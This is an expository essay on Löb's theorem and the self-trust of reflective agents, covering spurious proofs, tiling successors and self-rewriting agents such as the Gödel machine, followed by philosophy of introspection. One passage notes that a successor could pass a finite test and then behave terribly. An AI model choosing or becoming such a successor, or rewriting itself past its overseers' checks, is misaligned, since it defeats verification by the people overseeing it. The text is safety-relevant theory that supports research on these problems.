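A planner with access to its own source code could try to prove what it will do, instead of estimating how likely each action is. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases without running a program on any of them, so proofs seem like a good way for a planner to check its later decisions, or those of a more capable program it plans to build. However, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

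### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, and let □*P* stand for "*T* proves *P*". Since the point of a proof is to establish a truth, one might expect *T* to prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. Löb's theorem states that it does so only for statements that it proves anyway:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box P\to P,\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } P$$

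The argument uses three facts about provability in *T*. First, whenever *T* proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, *T* proves that if *P* → *Q* and *P* are provable, then so is *Q*. Third, *T* proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The argument also uses a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can obtain its own text by Kleene's theorem.

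Now suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* can reason as follows:

1. If *L* is provable, then so is □*L* → *P*, because the two are provably equivalent.
2. If *L* is provable, then □*L* is provable too.
3. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable.
4. By the assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P*. So if *L* is provable, then *P*.
5. Step 4 is what *L* states, so *T* has proved *L*.
6. *T* therefore also proves that *L* is provable, and by step 4 it proves *P*.

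If *P* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that *T* is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. This result is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions and become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like *L*. For example, one of these logics has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's argument, the agent then knows every statement, including false ones. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

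### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

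An agent that searches for long enough will find such a proof and take the 5. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and suppose that *P* is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the 5. The first half of *P* is true because the agent gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it also proves *P*.

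Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, but *P* is true only because the agent acts on it. A longer search doesn't help, since it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

This agent takes the 10 only by default, but the same trouble can arise without a default. Demski and Garrabrant consider another agent that checks shorter proofs first and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for each action. It takes the 10 when the world's program is simple, because the real payoffs then have a very short proof. If a more complicated program pays the same amounts, the shortest proof can be a spurious one, because a spurious proof doesn't have to work through the program.

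Adding uncertainty often fails as well. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can repeat the same argument for that 95% case. If the agent allows for hardware faults, every action has some probability, but it may then predict the wrong consequences. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and in that case it would probably do other harmful things too. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it keeps going left.

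### Acting against one's own proofs

One repair is to have the agent first look for a proof that it won take some action, and immediately take that action if it finds one. If the agent's formal system is consistent, it never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false.

The rule also blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent's system proved that taking the 10 yields 0. It can also easily prove from the world's program that taking the 10 yields 10. Together these results imply that the agent doesn't take the 10. If the first search is long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes the 10. The system can then also prove that the agent takes the 10, which makes it inconsistent. So a consistent system doesn't prove that taking the 10 yields 0.

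Demski and Garrabrant recommend a similar rule for agents that learn by exploring: an agent that is too sure of its next action should take a different one. Exploration can teach the agent what each action leads to, but only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it might conclude that what it learned applies only when it is exploring.

Even then, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not be put off by a theft that happens only as a rare, random exploration, but would be put off by a policy of stealing, which is visible in the code. Exploration therefore makes stealing look better than it is.

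The repair also has a problem within logic. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents a dilemma for an agent that receives a proof that it will take a particular action. An agent that goes along with such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent willing to defy them is vulnerable to *troll bridge* problems.

In a simple version of the troll bridge problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying at home. If the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent first follows the rule of defying proofs about its own action. If that rule doesn't apply, the agent stays at home if it can prove that it would get −10 for crossing, and otherwise it crosses.

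Let *P* be "if I cross, I lose 10", and suppose that *P* is provable. The agent would then stay at home unless the first rule made it cross, which happens only if its system has proved that it won't cross. In that case, the system could prove both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so the system would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*, and the agent stays at home, even though the bridge is safe if the system is consistent.

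The troll example shows that the repair fixes the choice between 5 and 10 without giving the agent a correct account of what would happen if it acted differently. It is no reason to expect the agent's particular mistake in practice, because no real troll reacts to whether arithmetic is consistent. People take the ten-dollar bill without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant think human decision-making involves something here that nobody yet understands.

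### Approving a successor

The same theorem affects an agent that wants to improve itself or build a more capable agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their draft, describes agents that "approve the construction of highly similar agents", so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent's way of reasoning and making decisions *tiles* if the agent would approve of a successor that reasons and decides in the same way. The successor may be a new agent or the same agent at a later time.

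Suppose that an agent takes an action only if its formal system *T* proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The agent knows that for any action *a* the successor takes,

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$$

But to approve the successor, the agent needs to know that Safe(*a*) itself holds. It therefore has to prove

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)\to\text{Safe}(a)$$

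for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then also prove Safe(*a*) for every such action, including the dangerous ones. So if *T* proves only true statements, the agent can't approve a successor that is just as careful as it is. This is the *Löbian obstacle*.

The agent could avoid the obstacle by predicting each of the successor's actions and proving that action safe. But then it would have to do the successor's work in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a more capable agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the analogy of visiting a new city, where you plan your route but not every step, and trust yourself to work out the rest when you get there. They use the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about an agent whose exact decisions you can't predict.

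An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ contain everything in $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, and so on. The sequence ends at $T_0$ because an agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve another agent that uses $T_0$. Each successor also proves less than the agent before it. For example, $T_1$ proves that $T_0$ is consistent, but $T_0$ doesn't.

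Starting with a higher system only delays the end of the sequence. Logicians can define a system that trusts every $T_n$ with a finite *n*, but an agent that uses it still has to give its successor one particular system. If it chooses $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, the sequence has at most a million more successors after that one. Logicians number still higher systems with infinite *ordinals*, but any sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing also ends after finitely many steps.

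### Ways round the obstacle

The sequence would never run out if each system trusted the next one up, but the simplest version of this is inconsistent. In that version, $T_0$ assumes that whatever $T_1$ proves is true, $T_1$ assumes the same of $T_2$, and so on. Because the systems are otherwise alike, $T_0$ can show that $T_1$ proves every arithmetical statement that $T_0$ does. $T_0$ therefore trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

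Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft presents two ways to prevent this. In the first, each $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$ only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Set theory is consistent, as far as mathematicians know, so no number encodes such a proof, and each system can check its own number. But $T_0$ can't prove that *all* the numbers pass, so it can't repeat the argument that made the simple version inconsistent. It can prove that a contradiction would follow if they all passed, so it also proves that one of them fails and that standard set theory is therefore inconsistent. An agent that uses $T_0$ can approve its successors, but it also believes something that is almost certainly false.

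Benya Fallenstein devised the second method, which introduces a number κ that the agent knows nothing about. If κ is above zero and the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The designers can show that this works for any finite value of κ. But the agent's own guarantee always has a time limit, which the agent can't find out.

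Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provability with a weaker notion, *assertibility*, which lets a system in effect confirm its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. An agent can then act on the conclusion that some action is permitted, but handing over decisions to a second agent is harder. Weaver solves this by letting the second agent think but not act. An agent that rewrites itself could similarly restrict which parts of its code it may change. Because the first agent stays in control, this approach suits a trusted adviser better than an independent successor.

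Some forum posts study the problem with a smaller puzzle. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program must say whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts some other program as its successor. It wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on.

By definition, a winner accepts only winners. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself wins, but it rejects a copy with a trivial change in the code. A program that accepts only provable winners also wins, but it rejects itself. Program *X* could instead accept *Y* if Peano arithmetic proves "if *X* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner", but then *X* accepts every program. If *X* accepts *Y*, the definition implies that *Y* is a winner if *X* is, which is the statement *X* needs a proof of. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that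 if "*X* accepts *Y*" is provable, then *X* accepts *Y*. By Löb's theorem, it then also proves "*X* accepts *Y*", so *X* accepts *Y*.

The post's own solution accepts *Y* if Peano arithmetic proves that *Y* can't lose in fewer steps than *X*. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. *X* trivially can't lose in fewer steps than itself, so it accepts itself. It also wins. It accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step, and neither can any successor it accepts. *X* therefore can't lose in two steps, so its successors can't either, and so on for any number of steps. This argument assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. People assessing the program can assume this without the program having to prove it.

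James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, from May 2025, changes the definition of a good program instead. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors meets this definition immediately, and accepts itself. It only needs to prove that each new successor will come with a proof, not that all future proofs are correct in advance of seeing them.

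This works only when the proofs match exactly. Payor's program rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of the successor's goodness *exists*, because Payor's program can't derive the proof itself from the fact that one exists. Payor calls the method brittle. An outsider also has to trust the formal system before concluding that the chocolate will really be accepted all the way down the chain.

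These methods let an agent trust its later self without outright inconsistency, but an agent can also trust its later self too easily. Demski and Garrabrant call this danger the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, with no deadline. Each day it concludes that its later self will make sure this happens, so it waits. Its later self does the same, and the agent never presses the button. The agent's beliefs are consistent, but its trust in its later self is unjustified.

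### Trust in one's later probabilities

An agent can also trust its later self to a degree. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of this. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proofs of them, and improves these probabilities as it thinks. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each statement on its list, where a share is worth 1 if the statement is true. It must set these prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

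This requirement also limits how today's prices can differ from later ones. If the inductor regularly priced some statements at 0.4 and could predict that they would soon trade at 0.6 on average, a trader could keep buying them early and selling them later. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the price of statement φ on day *n*, and $f(n)$ some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large *n*,

$$P_n(\varphi)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi)\big]$$

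where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day *n*. So the inductor doesn't expect its price to rise or fall on average.

But this isn't yet trust, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. Suppose the inductor prices φ at 0.5 and expects its later self to be certain about φ and always wrong. Its expected later price is still 0.5, but it clearly shouldn't rely on that price. A further theorem rules this out. Roughly,

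$$P_n\big(\varphi\mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

Suppose φ states that a particular, very distant digit of pi is 7. The inductor might assign φ a probability of 0.1 today. But its probability for φ, conditional on its later self assigning φ a probability above 0.9, should already be at least about 0.9.

The inductor can trust its later self in this way and still assign φ a probability of 0.1, because it doesn't expect to assign φ a high probability later. The deductive agent can't do the same, because if its system proves "if I prove φ, then φ", the system also proves φ.

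The theorem holds only if the inductor has slightly imprecise access to its later price. Let φ be the statement "on day *f*(*n*), the price of this statement will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposed the price would be 0.5 or above, it would know φ was false, so it couldn't defer to the price. The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp cut-off at 0.5 with a gradual one.

These guarantees also hold only in the long run. An inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and an agent can't learn from a proof of self-trust in the limit whether it has been thinking long enough to trust itself now. Payor raises a similar worry that an inductor may be badly wrong about safety for a finite time, which could be when safety matters.

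### Agents that maximise expected utility

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model look for an action that is provably good enough rather than the one with the highest expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents that maximise expected utility would want to rewrite themselves. The paper starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This removes the Löbian obstacle, but it doesn't show that such agents tile.

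Many agents can't trust a later self to follow the plan they prefer now. In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars. After heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent using ordinary causal or evidential decision theory refuses. If it could foresee this refusal before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

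*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. An updateless agent therefore pays. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, using its original beliefs. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Any policy that involves rewriting behaves outwardly like some policy that doesn't, so the second policy is just as good. The condition on rewards is necessary because an agent rewarded for changing its code would have a reason to do so.

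Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation makes all the decisions, so the agent never has to trust a later one. In the other version of the theory, the agent works out each response separately, while still using its original beliefs:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big]$$

Here $\pi^*(o)$ is its response to observation *o*, and *u* is its utility.

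This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on each of two occasions. It knows which occasion it is, but on the second it can't remember what it pressed on the first. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to pressing green on the other occasion, whatever it presses on this one, then green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It presses red if *q* is below one third. It would then gain from a rewrite that forced it to press green both times.

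The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* therefore assumes that such problems don't arise and that each rewrite changes only one response. The proof compares a rewrite, which forces a later choice, with an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. The rewrite is worth as much as that action would be if the agent later made the same choice anyway. The action would be worth at least as much if the agent made the best possible later choice. The agent believes its own later choice will be that good, so it expects to gain nothing from the rewrite. It needs to know only the rule that will produce the later choice, not the choice itself.

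But the agent must estimate the *value* of that choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call this assumption rather strong, and it seems to include much of the trust the theorem was meant to explain. They also describe their proofs as sketches and don't yet have a version for agents with limited computing power. Logical induction is their starting point for one, but an updateless agent keeps relying on its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs are mostly arbitrary.

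*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the strong assumption. If the agent's estimate of what its later choice will achieve is at most ε too low, and the other assumptions hold, the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. The paper also shows that, under further conditions, the average preference for rewriting falls to zero for agents that face the same decisions repeatedly and learn.

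One set of conditions restricts how the agent's different decisions can affect each other. Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, though less and less often. An agent that makes the decision only once can't do this. The agent doesn't need to try any irreversible rewrite, because it can test the outward action together with the choice that the rewrite would force. Because the result concerns an average, a rewrite can still look much better on rare occasions, and a single irreversible rewrite on one of them could undo everything.

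### From the Gödel machine to agents that test their changes

The best-known design for an agent that rewrites itself based on proofs is the *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that starts with one program for its task and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, utility function and knowledge of its environment. When the machine proves that a rewrite would be useful, it makes it.

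The proof has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for others. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, not just better than the program it replaces. In *2006* (2007), he adds that the axioms can describe the machine's own software without circularity, and that the machine may rewrite or destroy its proof searcher if it can prove this is best.

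The machine can use only improvements that it can prove are useful. To adopt a faster calculation method, it may need to prove little more than that the method gives the same answers sooner. Other rewrites are useful because the new version will find proofs and act on them. To approve one of these, the machine has to show that acting on those later proofs will do good, and it can run into the Löbian obstacle. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proof-based agents still have to assume a prior over environments.

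Recent systems keep the idea of an agent that edits its own code but drop the requirement for proof. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it selects some agents from the archive and has them modify their own code, then tests the new agents on programming tasks. It keeps those that still work, even if they aren't the best, because a mediocre agent may lead to a better one later. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents can't change the process that selects parents and maintains the archive.

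In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a language model change its own program while it runs, including the part that decides how to make changes. They give it general objectives but no fixed procedure for improvement, and report that it outperformed hand-designed agents in several areas. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit its own procedure for making changes.

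Testing an agent's present performance doesn't show how good its successors will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore evaluates an agent partly by its *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. Its designers meant this to approximate the Gödel machine, which would consider all the later effects of a change.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any of these systems from accepting a successor, because they need only a good test result, not a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. Hibbard made a similar point about AI in general in 2014, noting that its recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that such agents will be unable to improve themselves.

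But a test can miss failures in situations it doesn't include. Tětek and colleagues' nearly perfect agent could choose a successor that behaves well for 65 steps and terribly on the 66th, and that successor would pass a 50-step test. Judging an agent by its descendants helps only if the problem shows up in them before the system has to choose. An agent that learns from experience can also have a version of the five-and-ten problem, like the swimmer whose low expectations kept it from ever leaping.

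The obstacle would matter again if designers allowed an agent to rewrite itself only with a proof that the change was safe. They could still approve improvements with limited, checkable effects, such as a faster calculation. For a successor that will approve changes of its own, they could follow Payor's approach and require a new proof for each change when it comes up. But they would have to rely on their own trust in the formal system, because the agent can't prove that the system is sound.

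## Self-knowledge as inner perception, and the rival accounts

A planner can predict its own behaviour well but know nothing about its current mental states. Self-AIXI's self-model, for example, learns from a record of the agent's past actions, and an observer with the same record could learn just as much. Introspection seems more direct. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define it as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. By this definition, someone who notices that they are losing their temper and leaves the room is introspecting, but a scientist who works out their own mental state from a brain scan isn't, because the information usually can't guide their behaviour at the time.

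Suppose a delivery robot has concluded that a lift is out of order, and someone asks it whether it believes the lift works. The robot could read the conclusion from its memory, look at the lift again and answer from what it sees, or notice that it has been taking the ramp all morning and infer that it must think the lift is broken. Philosophers have proposed something like each of these as an account of how people know their own minds. Kammerer and Frankish are willing to extend their definition to states that only work like beliefs, so we don't have to settle whether a robot has a mind before asking how it would know its own states.

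### Armstrong's scanner and Lycan's monitors

Reading the conclusion from memory is closest to higher-order perception, also called inner-sense theory. John Locke proposed a version of it in 1690, and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong revived it in 1968. According to Stoljar, in *Armstrong’s Just-so story about Consciousness*, Armstrong thought that perceiving something means acquiring beliefs about it, and that introspection is perception of one's own mind. He proposed that the brain contains a self-scanner, a causal system that reliably records some of the brain's own states. The American philosopher William Lycan later described the scanner as a set of attention mechanisms that pass on and coordinate information about mental activity.

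According to the theory, people find out about their mental states by monitoring them, and a mental state is conscious only if this monitoring is directed at it. A person can accept the first claim, about introspection, and reject the second, about consciousness. For instance, engineers could give the delivery robot a device that reads its memory without supposing that the device makes anything conscious.

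Mental states that seem to occur without consciousness support the claim about consciousness. Armstrong's example is a long-distance driver who "comes to" and realises he has driven for miles without being aware of it, although he must have seen the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* adds blindsight. People with damage to part of the visual cortex say they see nothing in one region of their visual field, yet they can guess quite accurately whether it contains an X or an O. Inner-sense theorists say these people see the letter but have no inner perception of seeing it.

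Stoljar objects that the driver also wasn't paying attention to the road, and that this may be the important difference. Lycan, who no longer holds the inner-sense theory, came to a similar view. He had argued that another mental state must represent a conscious state, because we are aware *of* our conscious states and being aware of something requires a mental state about it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains, he gave up the second premise in a 2014 paper with Wesley Sauret. They argue that attention can make someone aware of a mental state by selecting it, without representing it.

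Armstrong also argued that minds need introspection, because someone doing a calculation in their head must be aware of the stage they have reached to know what to do next. Stoljar replies that each step only has to depend on the result of the last one. A person who multiplies 17 by 6 has to use the intermediate results 60 and 42, but needs to think only about numbers, not about their own mind. AlphaZero's search likewise builds on its earlier estimates without needing to represent them as its own.

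### Why the monitoring can stop

If a state is conscious only when another state monitors it, consciousness may seem to require an endless series of monitors. The usual reply is that the monitoring state doesn't have to be conscious. When someone sees a red light, their seeing is a state that represents the light, and a second state represents the seeing. The seeing is conscious, but the second state isn't, so it needs no monitor. If the person then turns their attention to their seeing, a third state represents the second and makes it conscious too. Ordinary conscious sight therefore takes two levels and introspection takes three, with the top level always unconscious.

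These levels don't have to reproduce what happens below them, unlike the nested simulations of a planner that runs a copy of itself. A program can log a robot's conclusions without needing another program to record what it does.

### Objections to inner sense

Seeing feels different from hearing, and each outer sense has its own feel. Fred Dretske and others objected that inner sense has none. If you concentrate on your experience of a red rose, you notice only more about the redness of the rose. Inner-sense theorists can answer that, on their view, a state has a feel only when a higher-order state is directed at it, and inner perceptions normally have no such state directed at them. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the claim about consciousness. Someone who holds only the claim about introspection can answer more simply that a monitor can do its job without producing sensations.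 Lycan conceded that inner sense differs from the outer senses in this respect, but thought other considerations outweighed the difference.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that an inner scanner would have to be almost as complex as the visual system to represent a visual experience in full detail, and it isn't obvious why evolution would have produced one. Perhaps such a scanner helped our ancestors understand and manipulate each other. The objection has less force for machines, because a designer can build a monitor that tracks only a few useful quantities, such as the machine's confidence.

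Sydney Shoemaker objects that if introspection were a kind of perception, a person could lack it as a blind person lacks sight. Such a *self-blind* person would be rational, have beliefs and pains, and understand what beliefs and pains are, but could learn about their own only in the way that other people learn about them. Shoemaker thinks this is impossible. In Stoljar's statement of Shoemaker's thesis, it is a necessary truth that a rational person in a certain mental state will believe that they are in it, provided that they can form the belief, the matter is important to them and they have no evidence against the belief.

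The thesis is plausible for extreme pain, but it would be false of extreme debt, since a rational person can be deeply in debt without realizing it. Stoljar points out that some mental states are more like debt in this respect. For example, English speakers know when they can shorten "want to" to "wanna", but they can't state the rule and may not believe that they know one.

For beliefs, Shoemaker imagines a self-blind man called George. Because George is rational, he can see that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". So if he thinks it is raining and someone asks whether he believes it is, he will say yes. He will talk and act just like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, so there seems to be no reason to deny that he has it. A defender of inner sense can reply that George has found another way of knowing his beliefs. The argument shows that a rational person can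 know their beliefs without an inner sense, not that people lack one. It is also weaker for states that George can't work out from his view of the world, such as rising irritation.

Stoljar adds that Armstrong's argument about mental arithmetic counts against Armstrong's own theory. If thinking rationally requires awareness of one's thoughts, a rational thinker can't be self-blind about them, which is Shoemaker's view.

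Any sense can malfunction, so an inner sense might represent a perception of red as a perception of orange. The person would then be inclined to judge that a tomato is red but seems orange, without being able to explain the difference. This never appears to happen, and many people think that nobody can be wrong about how things seem to them. Lycan thought such errors were possible. Patients on morphine sometimes say that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them, and he suggested that it may only *seem* to them that they are in pain.

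Kidd (2014) argues in *The idols of inner-sense* that inner sense can fail, but that when it succeeds, the awareness it produces couldn't exist without the state it is about, and so can't be wrong about it. He rejects both the view that inner sense is infallible and the view that it is as fallible as eyesight. Inner sense, on his account, is roughly like a program that stores a value's location instead of copying the value. A copy can go out of date, whereas looking up the location always retrieves the current value, though the program may have stored the wrong location.

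Such errors are a much bigger problem for the claim about consciousness than for the claim about introspection. If the robot's monitor misreads its memory, the robot has made a mistake about itself, and nothing more needs explaining. But if monitoring is what makes an experience conscious, an inner-sense theorist has to say whether the person with the faulty monitor experiences red or orange.

Georges Rey objected in 1983 that ordinary computers monitor their own processes, so if monitoring is enough for consciousness, a laptop is conscious. One answer is that the monitoring has to be directed at psychological states, and a laptop's temperature isn't one. But a planner has states that work like beliefs and goals, and a programmer could easily make it keep track of them. Lycan answered that consciousness comes in degrees, so a machine with a few crude monitors would have very little of it.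 Teaching notes from the University of Hong Kong question what the degree would depend on, since neither the number of monitored processes nor the complexity of their connections seems to matter much. They give the example of a sewage system with many monitoring processes and a light that shows whether everything is working.

Lycan didn't think that machines were a special case. His National Humanities Center essay *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) argues that an objection to machine experience must either apply equally to a materialist view of people or point to a substantive difference between people and machines. Some higher-order theorists accept that machines could be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* notes that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theory, co-wrote a 2017 article about potentially conscious self-driving cars.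 Rey's laptop is not a problem for inner-sense theory as an account of introspection, though, because the laptop simply has a primitive form of introspection.

### Higher-order thought

David Rosenthal agrees that a mental state is conscious when its subject is suitably aware of it, but holds that this awareness is a thought. On his theory, a desire to leave is conscious if it causes the thought "I want to leave", and the thought itself is usually unconscious. The thought must not come from conscious inference. If you conclude from a therapist's arguments that you hate your boss, the hatred may still be unconscious.

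Thoughts require concepts, but perceptions may not. Rosenthal uses this difference to argue that higher-order thoughts shape experience. His example is that people learn new concepts in a wine-tasting course, and wine then tastes different to them. Critics reply that "oaky" is a concept of the wine, not of the experience, so the course may have changed how people perceive wine rather than how they perceive their own minds.

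Another difficulty is the number of thoughts this requires. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of hundreds of details at once, and would need either a thought about each or a few very complicated ones. Perhaps experience is less rich than it seems, and people become conscious of a detail only when they attend to it. Experiments in which people fail to notice large changes in a picture give this some support. Carruthers once proposed that, to be conscious, a state only has to be available to cause such a thought. Rosenthal answered that being disposed to think about something doesn't make anyone aware of it. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories of consciousness.

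Rosenthal also accepts that a person can have the thought without the state. Some dental patients report pain even though the nerve is dead, apparently because fear and the vibration of the drill make them think they are in pain. On his view, the thought is enough for a conscious experience of pain. Critics suggest that expecting pain may have caused real pain, just as expecting relief can reduce it. Ned Block adds that it would be mysterious if merely *thinking* one is in pain were as awful as pain. Other higher-order theorists, such as Rocco Gennaro, hold that a conscious experience requires both the thought and the state it is about.

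On Rosenthal's account, the delivery robot would need concepts such as "belief" and "goal" to know its own states, and its belief about the lift would have to trigger the thought that it has that belief. A robot with an inner sense could register a difference between two of its states before it had a concept for either. We might therefore tell the two accounts apart by testing whether a machine can respond to differences among its own states before anyone has taught it to classify them.

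### Looking at the world instead

Liu and Price's case against act credences drew on *transparency*, the idea that people answer questions about their own minds by looking at the world. Gareth Evans described this for belief in 1982, and Alex Byrne turned it into a rule, which Kammerer and Frankish give as "If P, then believe that you believe that P".

The rule gives you true conclusions about your own beliefs, although it looks like a bad inference because the fact that it is raining is no evidence that you believe it is. To follow the rule, you have to judge that it is raining, and by then you believe it, so your conclusion about yourself is true even if you are wrong about the rain. This would explain, without requiring a scanner, why people are so reliable about their own beliefs. Following the rule is also close to what George does.

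A machine that can answer questions about the world needs very little extra to follow Byrne's rule. However, the rule gives the machine's conclusion when asked, which may not be the state that has been guiding its behaviour. If the delivery robot has avoided the lift all morning, but looks at it again when asked and finds it repaired, the robot will report that it believes the lift works. The rule also gives no access to facts about a belief other than its content. Kammerer and Frankish note that people can't tell by introspection when they formed most of their beliefs, whereas a computer easily keeps track of when it last changed a file.

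### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran explains transparency differently. He argues that when someone asks what you believe, you normally answer by making up your mind, and you can speak with authority because the answer is up to you. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, contrasts this with being an "expert witness" to your own mind. For example, a person may discover from their behaviour that they have a bias they reject on reflection. They know about the bias as they might know about someone else's, and they can't get rid of it just by concluding that it is wrong. Rousse regards such alien attitudes as exceptions.

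According to Rousse, a subject with this kind of self-knowledge must be able to follow the norms of a practice, form commitments about what is true, keep them over time, notice when they conflict with each other or with new evidence, revise them when they turn out to be mistaken, and explain this to other people. Language models adjust their output to a conversation in sophisticated ways, but Rousse asks whether a model revises an earlier claim *because* it was wrong or merely changes state in response to new input. One could test this by sometimes giving a model good evidence against a claim and sometimes merely insisting that it is false. A model that makes up its mind should respond to the evidence but not to the insistence, and should correct whatever it had inferred from the claim.

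The typical failure on Moran's account is a conclusion that doesn't guide what the person does, as when someone sincerely decides that flying is safe but still refuses to board. Similarly, a planner may adopt a plan today and drop it tomorrow. In both cases, sincerity can't replace a record of following through. Moran's account also covers only attitudes that respond to reasons. It excludes headaches, for example, because people don't find out that they have one by making up their minds.

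### Interpreting oneself

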